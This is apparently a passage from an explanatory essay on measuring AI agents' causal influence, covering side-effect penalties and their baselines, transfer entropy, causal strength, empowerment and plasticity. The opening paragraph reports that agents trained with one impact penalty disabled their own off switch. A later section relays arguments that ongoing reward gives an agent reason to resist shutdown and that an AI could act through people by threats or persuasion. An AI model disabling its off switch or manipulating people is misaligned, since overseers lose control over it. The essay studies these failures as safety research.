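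The formula counts only lost options, not gained ones. In one test with an inaction baseline, agents trained with this penalty disabled their own off switch, while agents whose penalty also counted gains did not. Attainable utility preservation considers the agent's ability to achieve various goals instead of the states it can reach. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends this method.

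Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in gridworlds, small boards on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. The simplest is the starting state. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and touching the dish makes it neither faster nor slower. When the baseline was the starting state and the distance measured lost options, the agent took the sushi off the belt. The customer eating the sushi would have been an irreversible change, and with this baseline every change since the start counts as the agent's.

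The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In another gridworld, a vase is moving towards the end of a conveyor belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. Since the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase stays whole. When the penalty took account of journey length, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The baseline correctly measures the agent's influence here, because the agent saved the vase, but penalizing that influence gives the agent a reason to undo a good effect.

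The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. Each action then incurs its penalty once, and the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. But if the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling at the next step, so its breaking is part of the baseline. Researchers therefore usually project the actual and baseline states forward with an idle agent and compare the results.

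This accounts for the falling vase but not for every delayed effect. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues describe an agent that must open the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. They recommend running the baseline from the start. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still prefers the stepwise version, on the grounds that it doesn't punish one action repeatedly and never punishes inaction.

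Whether the agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect was the purpose of the task. Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, suggests handling this through the reward, by rewarding the agent in every state where the vase is intact instead of once for lifting it. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no final state to reward, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to resist being shut down. They would instead use a causal graph and forbid the agent from interfering with anything causally downstream of its goal.

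Doing nothing can also be a drastic act. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing means a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the stepwise baseline doesn't penalize the agent for spilling it. A baseline of following the road would be better, but somebody has to write it for each task, and whoever writes it can influence the result. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which sets out how to price the risks of AI agents' actions, deals with this by contract. The parties list the outside systems that count, such as ledgers and databases, and fix the default action in advance, so that the operator can't pick a favorable one after seeing the price. The result still depends on the baseline they choose.

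### Effects that pass through other people

The other people in the gridworlds do the same thing whatever the agent does, but real people react to it. Alex Turner, one of the researchers who introduced the stepwise baseline, considered an AI that moves a vase and a person who reacts by breaking it. The person would not have broken the vase if the AI had done nothing, so plain removal counts the breakage as part of the AI's influence. An AI that has to keep its influence low then has a reason to stop people from doing anything that its actions might prompt. Turner calls such an agent "clingy".

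Turner tried comparing the actual world with one in which the AI does nothing, but people behave as though it had acted. A person's decision then occurs in both worlds, so it isn't counted as an effect of the AI. This fails if, for example, the person could break a vase only because the AI had moved it. Turner therefore repeats the comparison after every step of the AI's plan, and counts only effects that also occur in what actually happens. Under this rule, an AI that pushes a vase off a table and catches it has caused no breakage.

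Holding people's reactions fixed misses the influence the AI has through them. Suppose it gives an order, a person obeys, and the vase breaks. Plain removal gives the AI an influence of 1 over the vase. With the person's reaction fixed, the vase breaks in both worlds, so the influence is 0. By this measure, Oberman's adviser, which acts only by talking, would have no influence on anything beyond the conversation.

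Turner concluded that the trade-off may be fundamental. A measure that attributes everything people do to the AI gives it a reason to restrict them, while one that treats people as incorruptible lets it act through them by threats or persuasion. Plain removal seems the better choice for measuring only how much the AI changes, because an effect that passes through a person is still an effect. Holding people's reactions fixed is an attempt to assign blame, and Turner doubted that any formula could do that without a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable. The formula would have to distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who breaks it for their own reasons.

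## Measuring the strength of a causal link in bits

Comparing the world with and without the agent gives a distance of zero for MASKED, although the action there makes a difference every time. Statisticians and information theorists have worked on the smaller problem of measuring the strength of one arrow in a causal graph, from an action A to an outcome Y. Janzing and colleagues point out that the graph and its probabilities already contain all the information about the effects of interventions. A number for strength is still useful because no graph includes every link, and whoever draws one has to decide which links are weak enough to leave out.

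### Average causal effect

The simplest measure, the average causal effect, isn't in bits at all. For variables that are 0 or 1, it is

ACE = P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)).

In COPY this is 1 − 0 = 1. For the trading program it is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, so a sale raises the probability of a price fall by ten percentage points. In MASKED it is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, because changing A from 0 to 1 raises Y from 0 to 1 when the hidden coin Z is 0 but lowers Y from 1 to 0 when Z is 1, and these effects cancel in the average. THERMOSTAT also gives 0, because an action set from outside no longer follows the disturbance, so Y has an even chance of being 1 whichever action is set.

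If Y is a number instead of a bit, the usual version takes the difference between the two means. A trading program that made a share price swing twice as widely around the same average would score zero. The analysis of variance, which measures the share of the variation in Y that comes from A, handles some of these cases but not MASKED, where knowing A doesn't reduce the variance of Y.

The average causal effect still has two practical advantages over the measures in bits. A randomised trial can estimate it directly, and its sign shows whether the action makes the outcome more or less likely.

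### Transfer entropy

The physicist Thomas Schreiber proposed transfer entropy in 2000 for processes that run over time. Mutual information was then the standard tool, but it is symmetric, so it can't show which of two processes drives the other. Schreiber's measure asks how much A helps to predict the next value of Y for someone who already knows Y's own past. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* writes it as

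T(A → Y) = ∑ p(yₜ₊₁, yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, aₜ) log₂ [ p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, aₜ) / p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾) ],

where yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ stands for the last k values of Y. This is a conditional mutual information, which means the mutual information between A and the next Y within each possible history of Y, averaged over the histories. Economists use a linear relative of it under the name Granger causality. Much of its appeal is that it needs only records, with no experiments and no causal graph.

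In EXCHANGE, the next Y always equals the present A. With k = 1, the observer knows only the present Y, which carries no information about A, so the transfer entropy is 1 bit. With k = 2, the observer also knows the previous Y, which equals the next Y, so the transfer entropy falls to 0. The standard advice is to make k as large as possible, to avoid mistaking the influence of Y's own past for a transfer from A. That advice gives the wrong answer here, because anyone who set A would set the next Y. *Quantifying Causal Coupling Strength* (2012) objects more generally to measures whose estimation requires a somewhat arbitrary truncation, and gives transfer entropy as the example.

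Janzing and colleagues concede that the example is a little unfair. No amount of observation could distinguish EXCHANGE from a world in which the two bits never interact and each simply repeats its own value from two steps earlier. They therefore add noise, so that each bit copies the other correctly with probability 1 − ε. The noise leaves traces of the real mechanism in the records, since A now predicts the next Y better than Y's own past does. If h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, the transfer entropy is

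T(A → Y) = h(2ε(1 − ε)) − h(ε).

When the error rate drops from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the transfer entropy falls from 0.21 bits to 0.06, while the mutual information between A and the next Y rises from 0.53 bits to 0.92. It is strange for a measure of a link's strength to fall as the link becomes more reliable.

Transfer entropy can also be positive when there is no causal link. If a third process drives A now and Y a moment later, A helps to predict Y without affecting it. Researchers can correct for this by also conditioning on the third process, if they know about it and have recorded it.

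### Information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, replaced observation with intervention. They compare the problem to tracking the water in a river by adding a dye that doesn't occur there naturally. Similarly, one could inject fresh noise into one part of a system and look for it in the other parts. But dye adds to the river without changing how it flows, whereas injected noise can change what the rest of the system transmits. They therefore calculate the flow from a causal model of the undisturbed system:

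I(A → Y) = ∑ p(a) p(y | do(a)) log₂ [ p(y | do(a)) / ∑ p(a′) p(y | do(a′)) ],

where the sum in the denominator runs over all actions a′. This is the mutual information that A and Y would have if someone chose A at random, with its usual frequencies but without regard to anything else. For the trading program it is 0.007 bits, compared with 0.56 bits of ordinary mutual information, most of which came from the news. In EXCHANGE the information flow is 1 bit, as it should be.

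Another example shows that records alone cannot always determine the strength of a causal link. A fair coin W sets two bits, X and V, so they are always equal. In one version, Z copies X. In the other, Z copies X when X and V agree and is a fresh coin toss when they differ. X and V never differ unless someone intervenes, so the two versions produce identical records. But if someone holds V fixed and varies X, the flow from X to Z is 1 bit in the first version and 0.31 bits in the second.

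The general definition allows other variables to be held fixed. Thequantity I(A → Y | do(Z)) is the flow from A to Y when someone imposes a value on Z, averaged over Z's usual values. It detects the influence in MASKED, where the plain flow is 0 but the flow with Z imposed is 1 bit.

It doesn't work for THERMOSTAT. If someone sets A and leaves D alone, Y is a fair coin whatever the value of A, so I(A → Y) = 0. If someone sets D, the agent sees it and responds with A = D. A then has only one possible value and can't carry information, so I(A → Y | do(D)) = 0 as well.

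This second zero depends on why A and D agree. Suppose a weather front W sets the disturbance D, and the agent copies W instead of D. D, A and Y have the same joint distribution as before, but setting D no longer determines A, and the flow from A to Y becomes 1 bit. Y still responds to A in the same way, so it is odd that the strength of the link between them jumps from zero to its maximum.

### What the two measures found in a cellular automaton

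*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* compares transfer entropy with information flow in a cellular automaton, here a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once based on their own state and the states of their two neighbours. The comparison uses rule 54, under which a cell flips if at least one of its neighbours is 1. The row develops a regular background, with cycles of up to four steps, and small patterns called gliders travel across it and collide. Researchers usually think of gliders as what carries information along the row.

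The paper measured the effect of each cell on its right-hand neighbour one step later. With a history of 16 steps, transfer entropy was high at the gliders and nearly zero in the background. A background cell follows a regular cycle, so its own past predicts its next state and its neighbour's state adds little information. Information flow was about as high in the background as at the gliders, because the same rule applies everywhere and changing a cell would change its neighbour in either place.

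Transfer entropy averaged 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits when also conditioned on the other neighbour. Information flow averaged 0.523 bits. A value near one half makes sense because the left-hand neighbour can make a difference only when the right-hand neighbour is 0, which happens half the time in the background.

The paper argues that both measures are right, because one is for prediction and the other is for causal effect. Causal effect is closer to what people mean by influence. But measuring information flow between single cells doesn't highlight the gliders, which are probably where anyone looking for something like an agent in the row would start. The paper leaves open whether a version for larger structures would do better.

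A further test measured both quantities between cells two places apart. Nothing can travel that far in one step under this rule, and information flow was correctly zero. Plain transfer entropy was above zero because the more distant cell was correlated with the nearer one, but it fell to zero when conditioned on the cells in between. With that conditioning and a history of only one step, transfer entropy averaged 0.521 bits for adjacent cells, almost the same as the information flow. So someone who can't intervene may be able to approximate information flow from records.

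This requires knowing which other causes to condition on and having records that include the relevant combinations of causes. In the paper's example, a short circuit starts a fire only when flammable material is nearby. If the records contain no short circuit near flammable material, transfer entropy will miss the link.

### Causal strength

Janzing and colleagues think of an arrow as a wire that carries the value of A to Y. They cut the wire and ask how much the behaviour of the whole system changes. The loose end needs some input, so they feed it an independent copy of A, meaning random values with the same frequencies as A but no connection to anything else. If P is the original joint distribution and P_cut is the distribution after the cut, the causal strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

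C(A → Y) = D(P ‖ P_cut) = ∑ p(a, z, y) log₂ [ p(y | a, z) / ∑ p(a′) p(y | a′, z) ].

Here z stands for the values of Y's other direct causes. A itself doesn't change, and neither do its effects on other variables.

In a vaccine example, older people ask for the vaccine more often because they are more afraid of infection, and it works less well for them. Cutting the arrow from a person's decision to the infection amounts to handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of who wanted one. Causal strength measures how much this would change the pattern of decisions, ages and infections.

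The paper's five postulates, for the strength C(S) of a set of arrows S, are as follows.

- **P0, the Markov condition.** If C(S) = 0, then P satisfies the Markov condition for the graph without S. The condition requires that each variable, given its direct causes, be independent of everything it doesn't affect. The average causal effect fails here. It is 0 in MASKED, but deleting the arrow from A leaves a graph in which Y is independent of A once Z is known, and this is false.
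- **P1, mutual information.** If A → Y is the whole graph, then C(A → Y) = I(A; Y). All the dependence between A and Y then comes from the arrow.
- **P2, locality.** C(A → Y) depends only on P(Y | direct causes of Y) and P(direct causes of Y). It doesn't matter why the causes are correlated, or what else Y affects. Information flow with D imposed breaks this rule in the example of the weather front. Transfer entropy breaks P1 and P2 together in EXCHANGE.
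- **P3, the quantitative Markov condition.** C(A → Y) ≥ I(A; Y | Z), where Z again stands for the other direct causes of Y. The arrow is the only source of this conditional dependence, so it should be at least as strong as the dependence.
- **P4, heredity.** If S is part of T and C(T) = 0, then C(S) = 0. When a whole set of arrows makes no difference, no part of it should make one.

COPY, MASKED and EXCHANGE all give 1 bit for the same reason. The true causes determine Y, so the numerator in the logarithm is 1. After the cut, Y takes its actual value half the time, so the denominator is 1/2. The derivation for THERMOSTAT takes five lines.

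1. Before the cut, (D, A, Y) is (0, 0, 0) or (1, 1, 0), with probability 1/2 each.
2. After the cut, A still equals D, but Y = D xor A′, where A′ is a fair coin independent of D.
3. Therefore P_cut(Y = 0 | D) = P_cut(Y = 1 | D) = 1/2 for either value of D.
4. So P_cut gives probability 1/4 to each of (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1).
5. C(A → Y) = 1/2 × log₂((1/2)/(1/4)) + 1/2 × log₂((1/2)/(1/4)) = 1 bit.

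The table shows all four measures for the arrow from A to Y. Information flow is calculated with no other variable imposed, and transfer entropy is calculated with a long history of Y and no conditioning on other causes. The coins in COPY, MASKED and THERMOSTAT are tossed again at each step.

| World | Average causal effect | Transfer entropy | Information flow | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
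| COPY | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| MASKED | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| EXCHANGE | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| THERMOSTAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| BACKUP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Why cutting an arrow counts for more than ignoring it

Causal strength is never less than the conditional mutual information that P3 mentions. To see why, split the ratio inside the logarithm into two factors:

p(y | a, z) / p_cut(y | z) = [ p(y | a, z) / p(y | z) ] × [ p(y | z) / p_cut(y | z) ].

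The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so averaging gives

C(A → Y) = I(A; Y | Z) + D( P(Y | Z) ‖ P_cut(Y | Z) ).

The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can't be negative. It is zero when A and Z are independent, as in MASKED, because an independent copy of A then has the same joint distribution with Z as A does.

The first term measures how much worse a forecaster does by ignoring the arrow and predicting Y from Z alone. In THERMOSTAT it is zero, because the forecaster sees D and knows from experience that Y is always 0, even without knowing that an agent exists. The whole bit of causal strength comes from the second term, because past experience would no longer predict Y once the arrow was cut.

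Both terms contribute to the trading program's causal strength of 0.072 bits, of which conditional mutual information makes up 0.035. About 95 per cent of the strength comes from days with no bad news on which the program held its shares. After a cut, the market would receive sales on half of all days with no bad news instead of a tenth, and some of those sales would push the price down. Information flow is a tenth as large as causal strength because it doesn't account for how well the program's usual behaviour fits the news.

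### Several arrows at once

To measure the strength of a set of arrows, Janzing and colleagues cut them all and feed each loose end its own independent copy. An earlier measure, by Ay and David Krakauer, kept the usual correlations between the loose ends. Under that measure, cutting both arrows into Y in THERMOSTAT would feed Y two equal bits, so Y would stay at 0 and the pair would have no strength. This breaks P4, because each arrow alone has 1 bit. With independent copies, the pair has 1 bit.

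Strengths are not additive, however. In THERMOSTAT, the two arrows each have a strength of 1 bit, and so does the pair. A set of arrows can even be weaker than one of its members. If the disturbance is 1 with probability 0.9, the arrow from A has a strength of 0.47 bits and the pair has 0.29 bits.

Redundancy has the opposite effect. Suppose three wires each carry a copy of the same fair coin flip to a receiver that outputs the majority value. Cutting one wire gives a strength of 0 bits, cutting two gives 0.42 bits, and cutting all three gives 1 bit. BACKUP is meant to test this kind of joint influence, but it still scores zero when both arrows are cut, because A and B are always 1 in that world. An independent copy of either is also always 1, so the cut makes no difference.

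The measure also behaves oddly when one source has many targets. If an AI system tosses a coin and sends the result to a million people, each of whom acts on it, the arrows have a total strength of a million bits, although one bit describes everything the system did. That total seems suitable for measuring how many people the system affected, but not how many different futures it could bring about.

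### Whether a robot can affect an object right now

A robot arm affects a block on a table only when it is close enough to touch it. Causal strength averages over all situations and so conceals this. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, measured influence in one situation at a time:

C(s) = I(A; S′ | S = s),

where s is the present state of the robot and its surroundings, and S′ is the next state of the object. They let the action be uniformly random instead of following the robot's own policy. If the action doesn't depend on the state, as here, the average of C(s) over all states is exactly the causal strength of the arrow from A to S′.

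To estimate C(s), they trained a neural network to predict where the object would be after each action, along with the uncertainty of the prediction. They then sampled 64 random actions in state s and calculated how much the prediction for each action differed from the average prediction. If the object would end up in the same place whatever the arm did, the estimate was near zero.

They tested the method in two simulations. In the first, an agent on a line has to knock an object towards a goal. In the second, a robot arm with seven joints picks up an object and moves it. The researchers also needed an independent way to tell whether the agent could influence the object in each state. On the line, they simulated the strongest push in each direction and checked whether the object moved. For the arm, they moved the gripper to 133,000 starting positions, recorded how far it could get in one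 step, and counted the object as within the arm's influence if it lay inside that range.

The table gives the average precision, which is 1 for a method that ranks every state with influence above every state without it.

| Method | Object on a line | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Causal influence | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Whether there was contact | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Uncertainty about the object's next position | 0.47 | 0.73 |
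| Attention weights of a Transformer network | 0.13 | 0.44 |

The arm could affect the object in 45 per cent of the test states, so a random ranking would have scored about 0.45. The attention weights did no better. In a harder set of states from a randomly moving arm, the arm could affect the object in only 3.3 per cent, and the new method's performance fell. It also missed some states in which the gripper hovered close to the object without touching it.

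Seitzer and colleagues then used the score to train robots. A robot that received it as its only reward learned to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air within about 2,000 attempts. When they added the score to the task's ordinary reward, the robot reached a 60 per cent success rate four times as fast as without it.

The score measures potential influence, not whether a particular action made a difference. An arm near the object scores high even when it moves away, because another action would have touched the object. The method covers only one step and an object chosen in advance, and it assumes that the robot can observe the full state.

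### Objections to causal strength

Causal strength depends on how often the agent takes each action. Suppose an AI system controls the main breaker of a power grid, and the power is on exactly when the breaker is closed. If the system opens the breaker on one day in a thousand, the link has a strength of 0.011 bits. If it never opens the breaker, the strength is zero, although the system could black out the grid at any moment. Janzing and colleagues accept this because they want to measure the influence that actually occurs. They note that channel capacity, the largest mutual information over all possible frequencies of the agent's actions, measures potential influence instead. They add that it is hard to estimate from sparse data because it counts actions that rarely or never happen.

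This defence is reasonable if "actually occurs" refers to variation in the agent's behaviour, but it is less convincing for an agent that always does the same thing. The lights are on because the system keeps the breaker closed every day, and an investigator would certainly call that actual influence. Comparing the distributions with and without the agent would detect it, provided the baseline was an open breaker.

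Another response is to let the user choose the frequencies. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2023) defines causal information gain as the average reduction in the entropy of Y when someone sets A according to a chosen distribution. In the paper's example, an ice-cream shop wants to raise its sales. The number of people wearing shorts shares 0.56 bits of information with sales, and advertising shares 0.41. But shorts have no effect on sales, because both depend on the weather. Causal information gain is therefore 0 for shorts and 0.41 bits for advertising.

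The measure also misses some kinds of influence, as Simoes and colleagues acknowledge. An intervention that raised the probability of a flood from 10 to 90 per cent would score zero because it would leave the entropy unchanged. In THERMOSTAT the causal information gain is −1 bit, because Y is certain while the agent is in charge but equally likely to take either value when someone overrides it. This figure is informative about the effect of overriding the agent, but it does not measure the agent's ability to determine Y.

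The strength of a link also depends on how the action is correlated with other causes. If the trading program ignored the news and sold on half of all days at random, its causal strength would be 0.054 bits instead of 0.072, although the market would respond to each sale exactly as before. *Quantifying Causal Coupling Strength* requires that the strength of a link not depend on how a third process drives both ends. Locality meets this requirement only partly, because the strength still depends on the size of the correlation, though not on its origin. I think some dependence is unavoidable for a measure of actual influence, because an agent that responds to its circumstances affects outcomes differently from one that acts at random.

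A more practical difficulty is that computing causal strength requires knowing the causal graph, with no hidden common causes. An analyst with no record of the news would draw a graph with a single arrow from sale to price. By P1, the strength of that arrow would be the full mutual information of 0.56 bits, about eight times the correct value.

With the right graph and an equation for Y, estimation is fairly simple. One shuffles the recorded actions among the cases, recalculates Y from the equation, and compares the new data with the old. In THERMOSTAT, though, one can't work out that equation from the records, because A and D never differ in them. Janzing and colleagues found that even in simulations with simple linear equations, the estimates were noticeably biased for some links and could be far off when a link was almost deterministic.

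Causal strength also fails to separate control from disturbance. In the version of DISTURBANCE that follows the same rule as MASKED, the arrow from the agent's coin to the weather has a strength of 1 bit, the same as in COPY, although the agent can't choose the weather. Choosing it would require seeing the hidden 20th digit of the start, so the formula in effect treats the agent as having information it doesn't have.

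Finally, causal strength describes arrows, while questions about AI systems usually concern whole agents and distant effects. Suppose an AI system sends a message, an official reads it, and a law changes as a result. By locality, the strength of the arrow from the system to the message is the same whether the official acts on the message or deletes it. The strength of the arrow from the message to the law doesn't measure how much of the message came from the system. Cutting the first arrow and looking only at the law can miss the system's influence, because the law may be just as likely to change after the cut as before. This happens in COPY, where Y is a fair coin with or without the arrow.

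Information flow is better suited to chains, because one can set the action and follow its effect through every intermediate step, but it is zero in MASKED and THERMOSTAT. In a supplement, Janzing and colleagues treat the total influence of one group of variables on another as an open difficulty and conclude that the right measure may depend strongly on its purpose.

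## Empowerment, or how much an agent could change what it observes

The AI system that could open a power grid's main breaker but never does has a causal strength of zero. Empowerment measures this unused ability. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the largest mutual information that an agent's actions could have with what it observes afterwards:

E = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ).

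Here A₁ to Aₙ are the agent's next n actions, and Oₙ is the observation right after the last one. The maximum is over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions. In information theory, a channel is anything that turns an input into an output, and its capacity is the most information a sender could get through it. For empowerment, the channel is the world, and the agent sends information with its actions and receives it with its sensors.

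Suppose an agent controls a lamp with a noisy switch, so that one time in ten the lamp does the opposite of what the switch is set to. If the agent uses both positions equally often, its action and the lamp share 0.53 bits of information. No other frequencies give more, so its empowerment is 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for the breaker. An agent that sets the switch to "on" only one time in ten shares just 0.21 bits with the lamp, but its empowerment is still 0.53 bits, because the formula doesn't depend on how often the agent actually uses each position. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, stresses that the measure concerns only potential information flow. Even an agent that seeks empowerment need not act with the frequencies that attain the maximum.

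Empowerment measures how much an overflow drain reduces the AI system's potential influence over the water tank. Suppose the level is 5. If the system keeps the valve shut, the level an hour later will be 5 or 4, depending on how much water the town draws. If it opens the valve, the level will be 7 or 6. An observer can therefore always tell from the next reading what the system did, and its empowerment is 1 bit. If a drain removes everything above 5, opening the valve always leads to a level of 5. Either action can then produce a reading of 5, and empowerment falls to 0.32 bits.

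When nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes that the agent can tell apart. A robot that may stay put or move one square in any of four directions can reach 13 squares of an open grid in two steps, which gives 3.7 bits. From a corner it can reach 6, which gives 2.6 bits. The number of action sequences grows quickly, reaching almost ten million with five actions and ten steps. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls channel capacity notoriously computationally demanding, so researchers often approximate it.

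### How empowerment depends on what the agent can see

In MASKED, the light is on half the time whatever the agent does, so an agent that can't see the hidden coin Z has an empowerment of zero. An agent that sees Z before it acts can choose A to turn the light on or off, so it has an empowerment of 1 bit. Likewise, in DISTURBANCE, an agent that doesn't know the start has no empowerment over the weather. An agent that knows the start exactly has 1 bit in the 95 per cent of cases where the push changes the weather at step 19, and none in the rest.

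| World | What the agent may or may not see | Empowerment if it can't | Empowerment if it sees this before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASKED | The coin Z | 0 | 1 bit |
| THERMOSTAT | The disturbance D | 0 | 1 bit |
| DISTURBANCE, storm or calm at step 19 | The start | 0 | 0.95 bits on average |

Empowerment also depends on what the agent observes, so it can include the hall light as influence and exclude the butterfly, even when both follow the same rule. It gives the right result for THERMOSTAT too, because the agent sees the disturbance and could have chosen either value of Y.

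If the agent learns the hidden coin Z only after acting, its observation consists of Y and Z, which together reveal A because A = Y xor Z. Its empowerment is then 1 bit, even though it can't choose whether the light is on. It can choose only whether the light agrees with the far switch. High empowerment therefore guarantees that the agent can produce different observations, but people might not describe that ability as control.

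### Agents that react as they go

In the 2005 definition, the agent commits to its whole sequence of actions in advance. Real agents usually see the result of one action before taking the next, which makes ordinary mutual information an unsuitable measure of their influence. Suppose an agent watches a daily toss of a fair coin that it can't affect, and each morning writes down the previous day's result. Over ten days, the mutual information between its actions and its observations is nine bits, all of which come from the coin's influence on the agent.

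Philippe Capdepuy, in his 2011 doctoral thesis, therefore replaced mutual information with directed information, which the information theorist James Massey had defined in 1990:

I(A → O) = ∑ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁).

Each term measures how much the actions so far reduce uncertainty about the next observation, given the earlier observations. For the agent that copies coin tosses, every term is zero. Information in the other direction, from observations to later actions, is nine bits. The amounts in the two directions always add up to the ordinary mutual information, a result known as the conservation law. Capdepuy's empowerment is the largest directed information from actions to observations that any policy could produce, including policies that respond to observations.

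The two versions can give different values. Suppose the hall light's far switch stays in one unknown position and the agent sets its own switch twice. Under the 2005 definition, the agent commits to both settings in advance and has no empowerment over the final state of the light. Under Capdepuy's version, its empowerment is 1 bit, because it can work out the far switch's position from the result of its first setting and then choose the second setting to turn the light on or off.

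### Plasticity, or influence in the other direction

Directed information can measure the agent's influence on the environment or the environment's influence on the agent, and Abel and colleagues build a theory on this symmetry. Their agent and environment share an interface, a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations. The agent maps the history so far to probabilities for the next action, and the environment maps the history so far to probabilities for the next observation. Swapping "action" and "observation" turns either definition into the other.

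Directed information starts at the first step and covers two sequences of equal length, so it can't answer a question such as how much the first week's observations affected the third week's actions. Abel and colleagues generalise it to any two windows of time, from a to b in one sequence and from c to d in the other:

I(Xₐ﹕ᵦ → Y꜀﹕d) = ∑ I(Xₐ, …, X_min(b,i); Yᵢ | X₁, …, Xₐ₋₁, Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁), for i from max(a, c) to d.

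The formula conditions on everything before the X window. This removes the effect of common causes, such as an early action that forced both a later action and a later observation. If the X window begins after the Y window has ended, the result is zero. One can also split either window into parts and add up the results, and the conservation law still holds when both sides are conditioned on the earlier history.

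Plasticity is the generalised directed information from an agent's observations to its actions, maximised over a chosen set of environments. Abel and colleagues want the definition to be precise and simple, to work for any time window, and to make no further assumptions about the agent or the environment. They also want plasticity to be zero for agents that their observations don't affect, never to be negative, and to grow with the observations' influence. They don't claim that these requirements fully determine the concept, and they expect to adjust the definition as better axioms emerge.

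They show that an agent's plasticity in a given environment is positive exactly when, at some step, learning the observations in the window reduces uncertainty about the action. An agent has no plasticity if it plays a fixed sequence, or if its actions depend only on the time or on its own past actions. In neuroscience and machine learning, "plasticity" usually refers to changes inside a brain or a network, but this definition depends only on behaviour. A thermostat that never learns therefore has plasticity too, provided the temperature varies.

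The paper's first main result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. The proof treats the environment as an agent whose "actions" are the observations it emits. The environment's empowerment is then the directed information from those observations to the agent's actions, which is how the agent's plasticity is defined. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, for example, Alice's moves are Bob's observations, so her empowerment is his plasticity. Since the result follows almost directly from the definitions, its main use is that anything proved about one quantity also holds for the other with the names exchanged. One consequence is that an agent has no empowerment in an environment that ignores its actions, however capable the agent is.

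The second main result is a limit on the sum. If the windows contain k observations and l actions, then

empowerment + plasticity ≤ min( k log₂ |O|, l log₂ |A| ),

where |O| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations and actions. (The paper's printed formula counts one symbol too few in each window, which would rule out any influence between a single action and a single observation.) By the conservation law, the two quantities add up to the total information that the actions and observations share, and this can't exceed the entropy of either sequence. An agent that reaches the limit with its empowerment has no plasticity left. The limit concerns one particular agent in one particular environment, so it restricts actual influence and not potential influence. It also applies only to a single pair of windows, which means that an agent can alternate between periods of learning and periods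 of control.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a coin toss sets the light. The lever works more often in each room further to the right, and in the last room it always works. The table uses five rooms and changes the example slightly by giving the lever an "on" and an "off" position. It shows the mouse's empowerment over the next state of the light and the uncertainty about the light that remains once the mouse knows its lever setting. That uncertainty limits how much the mouse can learn from the light.

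| Chance that the lever works | Empowerment | Remaining uncertainty about the light |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| 1/4 | 0.05 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 1/2 | 0.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 3/4 | 0.46 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit | 0 |

A lever that works half the time provides less than a fifth of the empowerment of one that always works. If the coin's bias drifts, a mouse that stays in the last room will never find out, because the light there shows only what the mouse has just done. Abel and colleagues suggest that designers balance plasticity and empowerment, since an agent needs enough plasticity to adapt and enough empowerment to steer. They also speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some of both.

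### Why a fixed deterministic agent scores zero

In a deterministic environment, an agent's past actions determine every observation. The observations add no information about the next action, so every agent has zero plasticity. By symmetry, a fixed deterministic agent has no actual empowerment, because its past observations determine its actions, so the actions add nothing to a forecast of the next observation.

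In the water-tank system, for example, the level determines what the valve does, so the directed information from the valve to the level is zero, even though the system has kept the town supplied for a year. Its potential empowerment at level 3 is 1 bit, because the maximum includes policies that would sometimes leave the valve shut.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the result for plasticity may look puzzling and offer two replies. The first is that a deterministic environment could not have unfolded differently, so the agent had no alternatives to react to. The second is that an agent with limited memory can still be uncertain. An agent that remembers only five observations has forgotten part of the history by the seventh step, so a deterministic environment may look random to it. A version of plasticity defined on the agent's memory or beliefs could account for this, but they leave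 the details to future work.

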